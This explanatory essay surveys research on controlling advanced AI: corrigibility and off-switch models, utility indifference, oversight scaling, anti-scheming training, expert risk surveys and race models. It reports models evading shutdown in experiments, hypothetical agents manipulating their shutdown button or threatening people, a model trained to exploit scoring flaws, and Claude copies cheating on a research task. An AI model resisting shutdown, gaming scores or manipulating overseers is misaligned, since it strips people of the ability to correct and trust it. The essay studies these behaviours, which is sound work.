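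*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple mathematical model of Russell's idea of a machine that is unsure what people want. A robot is deciding whether to take an action. Its goal is to do what is good for a particular human, but it does not know whether the action would be good for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

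Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

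Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. So this robot would defer even to a rather poor judge. It becomes much less tolerant as it grows more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
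|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what it should do gains nothing by deferring to a human, even one with perfect judgment, and loses something if the human might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. This is worrying because a superintelligence might regard its makers as similarly poor judges.

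Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem, because a robot that has no idea what people want cannot choose a useful action to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their model the human's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them what she wants, and then decide for itself.

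A more basic limitation, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, is that the robot in the game is already trying to do what is good for the human, and nobody knows how to guarantee that in a real system. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a machine that is uncertain about the wrong thing. Its goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and it is still learning what satisfies them. It would find out whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

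### Corrigibility and utility indifference

An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible AI would not deceive its makers, and it would repair a broken safety device or at least report it. Soares and colleagues study a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They want the agent to pursue its normal goal until someone presses the button, and then to shut down. It should not try to prevent or cause the press, and any new agents it builds must also obey the button.

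The obvious design gives the agent one score for normal work and another for shutting down after someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from normal work. If shutting down earns 50, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns 150, it has a reason to get them to press it, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might frighten them into doing so.

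The two scores therefore have to match, and they have to go on matching as the agent's prospects change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to do this. His motivating case is an AI whose makers keep a finger on a detonator. Such an AI would normally try to get control of the explosives or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it did not care whether they went off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent gets a compensation payment when someone presses the button:

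compensation = (expected normal score if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown score if somebody does)

If normal work is worth 100 to the agent and shutting down is worth 10, the compensation is 90, so the agent expects 100 either way. If normal work becomes worth 1,000, the compensation rises to 990. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not accept any loss in its normal work just to change the probability of a press.

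The design still fails three of the five requirements, including the one about new agents. Suppose the agent writes software for construction machines. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it won't if doing so takes any effort, because the compensation would rise to make up for whatever its shutdown score lost when the machines kept running.

The agent also has an incentive to manage the news. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal score, given no press, is 10. The compensation gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so it builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect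 on the coin. By the same reasoning, it would remove an existing arm that pressed the button whenever the coin landed heads. The agent will therefore sometimes cause a press and sometimes prevent one, and the requirements forbid both. A more powerful agent might commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointing result, so that people would shut it down.

Later work has made progress but has not removed the difficulty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a broad class of settings, including those where the agent can tamper with its own reward. The proof covers agents that maximize one stream of reward, so it doesn't rule out other designs. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify any goal so that the agent meets every requirement except the one about new agents,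 which an extension addresses. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. If it learned to escape human control, it would switch itself off. One objection is that it might threaten people to get them to shut it down sooner, though the paper considers this less serious than it sounds.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the danger justifies such measures. He compares an AI to his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. He argues that an urgent request can change what an agent prefers, because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes has a reason to obey. Thorstad concedes that developers may fail to make AI want exactly what they want, but he thinks it would take a much larger failure to produce an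 AI that would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Experiments give him some support. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of math problems and announced partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models evaded the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but was still 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models always complied when they were told exactly how to shut down. However, these models had little to gain from staying on except finishing a list of problems, so the results are weak evidence of how a system with a large plan of its own would behave.

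Thorstad also argues that corrigibility can make an agent less useful. One team trained simple agents, which collect coins on a grid, to have no preference between short and long runs. If a run lasts two steps but the agent can extend it to five by pressing a button, the trained agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many more coins the longer run would bring. This removes a motive for resisting shutdown, but it also makes the agent pass up opportunities that its owner would have wanted it to take.

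### What a proof from computability theory rules out

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that nobody can guarantee, even in principle, that a superintelligence will stay contained. The argument starts from the halting problem. In the 1930s Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

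No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would harm people. Given any program T, one could build a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so a perfect checker could be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

The argument is valid, but *On Controllability of AI* (2020), though pessimistic about containment, notes that it applies only to arbitrary programs. A developer needs to judge only the program she is building, and she can choose a design she is able to analyze. No method can decide for every program whether it stops, but it is easy to see that a program stops if it prints one line and ends. A checker could also approve only the programs it had proved safe. It would reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful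 one, and Turing's result does not rule out such a checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues compare the containment problem to deciding how certain tiny abstract computers behave. They note that about 40 of those with five working states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem is still undecidable.

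Alfonseca and colleagues recognize that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way, because it would take the state of the whole world as its input. This is a serious practical objection, since nobody has a mathematical definition of harm or can yet prove much about how a network of billions of learned numbers will behave. However, the undecidability proof does not show that these gaps in knowledge are permanent.

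### Training on written principles

Leading companies now describe in ordinary language how their models should behave, and train the models on the text. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic explains the reasons for the conduct it wants and keeps a small number of firm rules. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally give priority to not undermining human oversight, because its training may have given it mistaken beliefs or bad values. Anthropic is thus requesting corrigibility in prose instead of specifying it through a utility function. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is now based on faithfulness to human intent within limits that OpenAI sets, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026).

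In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a rule, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this awareness accounted for some of the improvement.

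### Looking inside models

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal computations represent. If it became reliable, developers would have evidence they cannot get from observing a model's behavior, and they could build Bostrom's tripwire for suspicious changes in an AI's goals.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the software that scores answers during training. Four teams then tried to discover the aim. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The result is encouraging for inspection, but the successful teams could search the training data for documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit. If a goal arose by accident, the training data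 might contain no such documents.

### Supervising systems that are better than their supervisors

Developers correct today's models largely by judging their answers, which becomes difficult when the answers are too good or too complicated for people to judge. Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep supervision working beyond that point. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, on the theory that a lie is easier to spot when an equally capable opponent points it out. Developers can also have trusted models monitor an untrusted model's work and refer anything suspicious to people.

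*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested weaker models overseeing stronger ones in several games and found that oversight succeeded less often as the gap in ability grew. With a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91 per cent, oversight succeeded 52 per cent of the time in debates, 14 per cent in a game of social deception and 10 per cent when the overseer had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code. People might bridge a large gap in steps, with each generation of AI overseeing one that is only slightly stronger, but an error at any step could carry over to all the later ones.

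Another approach is to study what a strong model learns from a weak teacher. Suppose the teacher answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the student would reach 80 per cent if trained on perfect answers. If the student reaches 70 per cent after training on the teacher's answers, mistakes included, it has recovered half of the gap. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when taught by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. It recovered much less when learning to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

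### Letting AI do the research

If AI can speed up research on capability, it may also speed up research on control. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem of weak teachers, using two small open models. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the gap in seven days. The copies of Claude recovered 97 per cent after five more days, for about $18,000.

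The best method also worked on new math problems, but it recovered only 47 per cent of the gap on new coding problems. When Anthropic tried it on one of its own large models, it made no statistically significant difference. The copies of Claude also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer.

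The experiment was unusually well suited to automation because a computer could score every idea immediately. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a superintelligence would be safe. An AI doing the research could deliberately propose a method that looked sound but had a subtle flaw, and people would have to find the flaw themselves or rely on another AI. Automated research can therefore make up for a shortage of labor sooner than a shortage of reliable judgment.

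### What would count as a solution

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a distinction close to Bostrom's. An AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. Developers can try to prevent this by changing the AI's options or how it values them, much as a shop can lock the till or hire honest staff. An AI's options depend on its surroundings as well as its abilities, so changing them includes improving security and offering the AI something it wants in return for cooperation.

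In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists four conditions for success. People must have avoided a bad AI takeover, built the dangerous kind of superintelligent agent, gained the main benefits of superintelligence, and become able to get a significant part of those benefits from the agents themselves. Never building such agents might be wise, but it would avoid the problem rather than solve it, as would locking one in a box forever. People could still meet these conditions with an AI whose values differ from ours, as long as it did not help to take over and did enough of the work they wanted.

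Carlsmith does not think that controlling an AI's options can meet this standard by itself. A superintelligence could use strategies that people could not anticipate or recognize as they happened. To block these, people would need help from something with superhuman abilities, and they would have to trust it. Stunting does not solve this problem, because a system without superhuman abilities is by definition not a superintelligence. Payment might work with an AI whose wants were modest or short-term, but it would work badly with one that had unlimited ambitions and could take what it wanted.

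He sees more promise in controlling the options of earlier systems, which could be too weak to overpower humanity but still able to do much useful research. He thinks people will probably also need a mature science of shaping a superintelligence's motives by the time anyone builds a full one. None of the measured results above comes from such a science. They show that training and inspection can improve how particular models behave, but they don't yet let anyone predict the motives of a much more capable model.

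### Careful engineering or decades of research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that developers can make the risk from AI very small through careful engineering, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed. He thinks it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. But he no longer thinks that care is enough at the present speed, and he wants companies and governments to slow frontier development. Kevin Kelly, by contrast, is confident that engineers will simply reprogram a faulty AI, whether or not development slows.

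Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the work to take far longer. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to that year's systems, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues had argued in 2015 that failing to make an AI corrigible is reason enough to abandon the approach that produced it.

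The two sides differ mainly over how much can be learned from weaker systems. If a superintelligence's faults are larger versions of those already visible in today's models, developers can practice on these models and improve their methods with each generation. If the decisive faults appear only when an AI is able to defeat its makers, that practice may teach developers little about how to handle them. Training has so far reduced several kinds of bad behavior, which supports Amodei on a narrow point, but all of this evidence comes from systems that people could still switch off.

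Automated research could bring the two estimates closer together. If AI made alignment research ten times faster, thirty years of work would take three. That would help only if people could check the results at the same pace. Even then, some forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the researchers at a leading company in less than three years.

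## Why many rank the control problem as a top priority

Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but science is full of unsolved problems, and most of them can wait. People who put this one near the top of the list rely on four claims:

1. Losing control of a superintelligence could be a total and permanent loss.
2. The chance of that happening is too high to neglect.
3. Most of the work has to come before anyone puts a superintelligence to use.
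4. Few people do this work, considering what is at stake.

The argument is much weaker if any of these claims is false. A large enough asteroid would end civilization, for example, but the chance of one hitting Earth this century is tiny. And if developers could fix a superintelligence after releasing it, as they fix other software, they could leave most of the work until after release.

### What people could lose

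Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as a threat to human survival because a superintelligence that escaped control might leave no survivors, whereas even the worst disasters in history left people who rebuilt. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

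People could also survive but permanently lose their say in anything important. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans. Many surveys combine extinction and permanent loss of power in one question, so their results don't estimate the chance of extinction alone.

### How likely researchers and forecasters think it is

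The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Different groups were asked differently worded questions about the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent when the question was about AI in general, but 10 per cent when it was about people's inability to control AI. Researchers evidently do not hold these estimates very firmly, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, and the narrower question should therefore have had the lower answer.

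They also disagree widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the general question range from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean is 16.2 per cent, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, are much less worried. In a 2022 tournament summarized by Grace and colleagues, Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. That question leaves out disempowerment and anything after 2100, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

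| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Spread or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Middle 90% of answers: 0 to 70% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% | 51% gave at least 10% |
| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | An extremely bad long-run outcome, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks | 5% | 38% gave at least 10% |
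| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 95% interval for the median: 0.10 to 0.75% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 95% interval for the median: 0.49 to 10% |

These answers predate the AI agents of 2026. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the researcher survey mentions a 2024 round with results "coming soon". It is hard to guess which way opinion has moved. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers moved their forecasts of human-level AI at least 13 years earlier, but the mean chance they gave an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

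*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. The experts estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe within five years if organizations carry on as they are. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or a comparable social harm. Because a single hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, the estimate is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

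Individual estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI with Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero. Yoshua Bengio said 20 per cent in 2023, and Dario Amodei has given 10 to 25 per cent for a civilization-scale catastrophe. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports some recent estimates from current and former employees of leading companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak publicly, and their colleagues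 may think differently.

Two other figures in circulation are not independent evidence. Kauk asked 241 language models the general question from the researcher survey, and the median answer was 10 per cent, but the answers probably reflect what people have written, including the surveys. The 75 per cent figure in some models of AI races is a scenario input, as Gan (2026) says in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

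### The expected loss

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and cutting that chance by 0.1 percentage points prevents 8 million expected deaths. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, the expected loss is still about 30 million deaths.

Priorities depend more on how far a given effort would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. If $10 billion of safety work cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would cost $1,250 per expected life saved, less than the few thousand dollars the best health charities need. If the work achieved only a hundredth as much, it would cost $125,000 per expected life saved. A donation to the charities would then do far more good, but a government might still fund the safety work, since American agencies value preventing one death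 at more than $10 million.

So the case for much more government spending on control does not depend on future generations, though the case for putting control above every other cause may. If 100 million people were born each year for the next 10,000 years, extinction now would prevent a trillion lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then save a billion expected future lives, 125 times the expected number saved among people alive today.

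Such large numbers can justify almost anything. A project that lowered the risk by one part in a billion would save 1,000 of those future lives in expectation, but many people would hesitate to spend a fortune on so small a chance. People have also long disagreed about whether someone who never comes into existence has lost anything. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, so it gives the trillion future lives no weight.

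### How few people work on it

In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a range of 200 to 1,000. It estimated that around $50 million was spent on the problem in 2020. Both the field and the AI industry have grown since then. A safety budget of $1 billion would be 0.15 per cent of the $650 billion in AI spending that four American companies had announced for 2026, as reported by Brookings.

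That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because much of the $650 billion pays for data centers that serve customers. It is also unclear what counts as safety work, since some of it makes products more reliable. Comparing safety research with capability research would be fairer, but outsiders rarely see how companies divide their computing power. Gan's model has laboratories putting 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, but these figures are assumptions too.

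In the 2023 survey, 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority than it had, up from 49 per cent in 2016. Grace and colleagues also asked about Russell's worry over badly chosen objectives. Of those who responded, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. An important and neglected problem can still be a poor choice today if researchers will have better tools for it later.

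### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

No superintelligence has existed yet, so there is no record of how often they escape control. Critics conclude that a figure such as 5 per cent is a feeling expressed as a number, and that multiplying it by 8 billion people only makes it look scientific. Expertise may not help much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Superforecasters have a better claim to forecasting skill, but they demonstrated it on questions that were settled within months or a few years.

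However, anyone who ignores the danger is also guessing that the probability is very low. Even a 0.01 per cent chance means 800,000 expected deaths, more than malaria causes in a year. Dismissing the problem as too unlikely requires confidence in a much lower probability than most of the surveyed groups gave, and the lack of data makes that confidence hard to justify too.

The objection is stronger against precise rankings. If the probability could be 0.4 per cent or 16 per cent, and nobody knows what an extra billion dollars would achieve, a calculation can show that the danger is too large to leave to a few hundred specialists, but not that the control problem deserves more money than preventing pandemics.

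### The case for present harms

Other critics would rather spend the effort on harm that AI is already doing. Saeri and colleagues note that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud hurt people every day. The victims are identifiable, and regulators can check whether a remedy works. AI researchers share much of this concern. In the 2023 survey, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by an AI with badly set goals was not among the five scenarios that worried the most respondents.

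Even with practical safeguards in place, the experts in the Delphi study also saw more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years from inequality and unemployment, from environmental harm, and from the concentration of power.

Money is a weak reason to choose between working on control and working on AI's present harms, since both receive very little compared with what companies spend on building AI. Some measures, such as independent audits and compulsory incident reporting, would serve both. The two causes compete more directly for legislators' time and for the few people who understand the systems well. People worried about control can argue that society can outlaw a biased hiring program after discovering the bias, but might be unable to correct a superintelligence at all. That is a reason to start on control early, though it doesn't help the applicants the program rejects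 in the meantime.

### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of the diseases that kill them and even reverse aging, so each year without it could mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Bostrom gives the most careful version of this argument. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he deliberately adopts a person-affecting view.

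In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, they have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, and so live about another 1,400 years on average. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, doing so raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would be 33 per cent if success added only 20 years to each life.

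Bostrom then lets the decision-maker wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. His results, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets out in full, include these best waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
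| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The rule behind the table is to wait as long as another year of safety work would prevent more deaths than occur during that year. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points, while 2.5 per cent of people die, so waiting is worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19 per cent, another year would lower it by only about two points, and the deaths during that year would cancel the gain. If safety research achieves nothing, waiting has no benefit, so launching at once is best in the model even at 80 per cent risk.

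That last result changes if people care less about the distant future. When Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3 per cent a year, the extra centuries are worth much less. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety doesn't improve, the best choice is then never to launch. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years before launching.

The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5 per cent a year would mean about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the real number. Bostrom chose the rate because it gives the right average lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the near future. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of eight months at his rate and 11 years at the actual rate of about 0.8 per cent. The best wait is somewhere between the two,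 because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more detailed model that separates the time until AGI exists from a pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then study the real system and use its help. In one scenario, AGI is five years away. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 50 per cent, and nearly six years if it starts at 99 per cent.

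If the decision-maker could also bring AGI forward, then at a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent the best plan would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80 per cent or more, hurrying is no longer the best plan in this scenario. The advice to hurry also depends on the assumed burst of progress after AGI arrives. If the finished system could deceive the people studying it, that burst might never come, and the earlier years of work would be more valuable.

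Old and seriously ill people have more reason than healthy young people to accept the risk of an early launch, because they may die before a late one. A treatment for aging that arrived without superintelligence would give everyone less reason to hurry. If people's death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI existed, and they discounted the future by only 1.5 per cent a year, the best pause in the same scenario would be about six years for a starting risk of 50 per cent and 22 years for 80 per cent. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom should have estimated the chance of such a breakthrough instead of treating it as a side case.

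Other readers objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, and also want their children to flourish and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a sound view and so worth analyzing separately. In 2003 he had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from an impersonal standpoint, which counts future people too. From that standpoint, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

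Delaying superintelligence by a year would lose a roughly estimated 62 million lives at most, assuming superintelligence would have prevented every death in that year. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, the expected number of lives saved by the delay equals that loss if the delay lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If we also count a trillion future people, a reduction of only 0.006 points is enough.

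### Why a priority need not mean a slowdown

Many researchers seem to think that control deserves far more effort and still want AI to advance quickly. In the 2023 survey, 70 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority, but only 35 per cent said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 per cent preferred faster progress.

Better safety methods can even be a reason to go faster, because they make launching less risky. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, presumably because they could persuade a reckless developer to launch that would otherwise have waited.

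The case for slowing down also depends on developers using the extra time for safety and on the work not shifting to less careful rivals. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the most dangerous work into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could leap ahead when it ended. A temporary halt could also become permanent, and nobody would ever get the benefits.

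Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer spends its own lead on it, because such a pause requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, and many of the pauses that come out best in his models last more than a year. To pause that long, a leader would need its rivals to pause too.

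## How competition lowers safety

A company that fears losing to a rival has a reason to do less safety work. How much less it does depends on how far ahead it is, how much its rivals mind losing, and what the competitors know about one another. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this pressure. In most of them, a race makes competitors less careful than they would be if they could all slow down together, but the models differ on whether more openness would help.

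### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s; otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

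A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e points if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 points if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to another team. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the strongest has a lead of D over the second. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety below s − D, so winning is worth slightly less than s − D to the second team. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

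(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but winning that way would be worth slightly less to it than losing, which is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing to the second team, so it will take almost any risk to win. The leader then has to cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

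Although every team in the model has the same enmity, this calculation uses only the second team's. A leader that would be happy for its rival to succeed still has to cut corners if the rival does not feel the same way. The leader can be completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as the rival's enmity.

Sharing the prize can lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added an agreement that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams regard this as only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as one of 0.56, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.36. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from such an agreement more often when the race is more dangerous. But the agreement only works if the winner keeps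 its promise, and a company with a very powerful AI might be able to ignore the courts.

### More teams and more information

A close rival is worse for safety than a distant one, and the top two teams tend to be closer together when more teams compete. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. With n teams, the leader's average lead over the second team is then μ/(n + 1). If μ is 2, that lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

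The size of μ shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A high μ makes the race safer, because a team gains little ground by giving up safety. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
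| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when the teams know who is ahead. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety and have the same chance of winning. A team that cuts safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but its AI also becomes more dangerous in every case where it would have won anyway. With two teams and a μ of 2, the added danger outweighs the better chance of winning, so both choose full safety. If the teams know who is ahead, a leader with a close rival has to cut its safety. A leader that is far ahead can remain fully safe, but this is no safer than it would have been without the information, so the one-sided races don't offset the added risk in the close ones.

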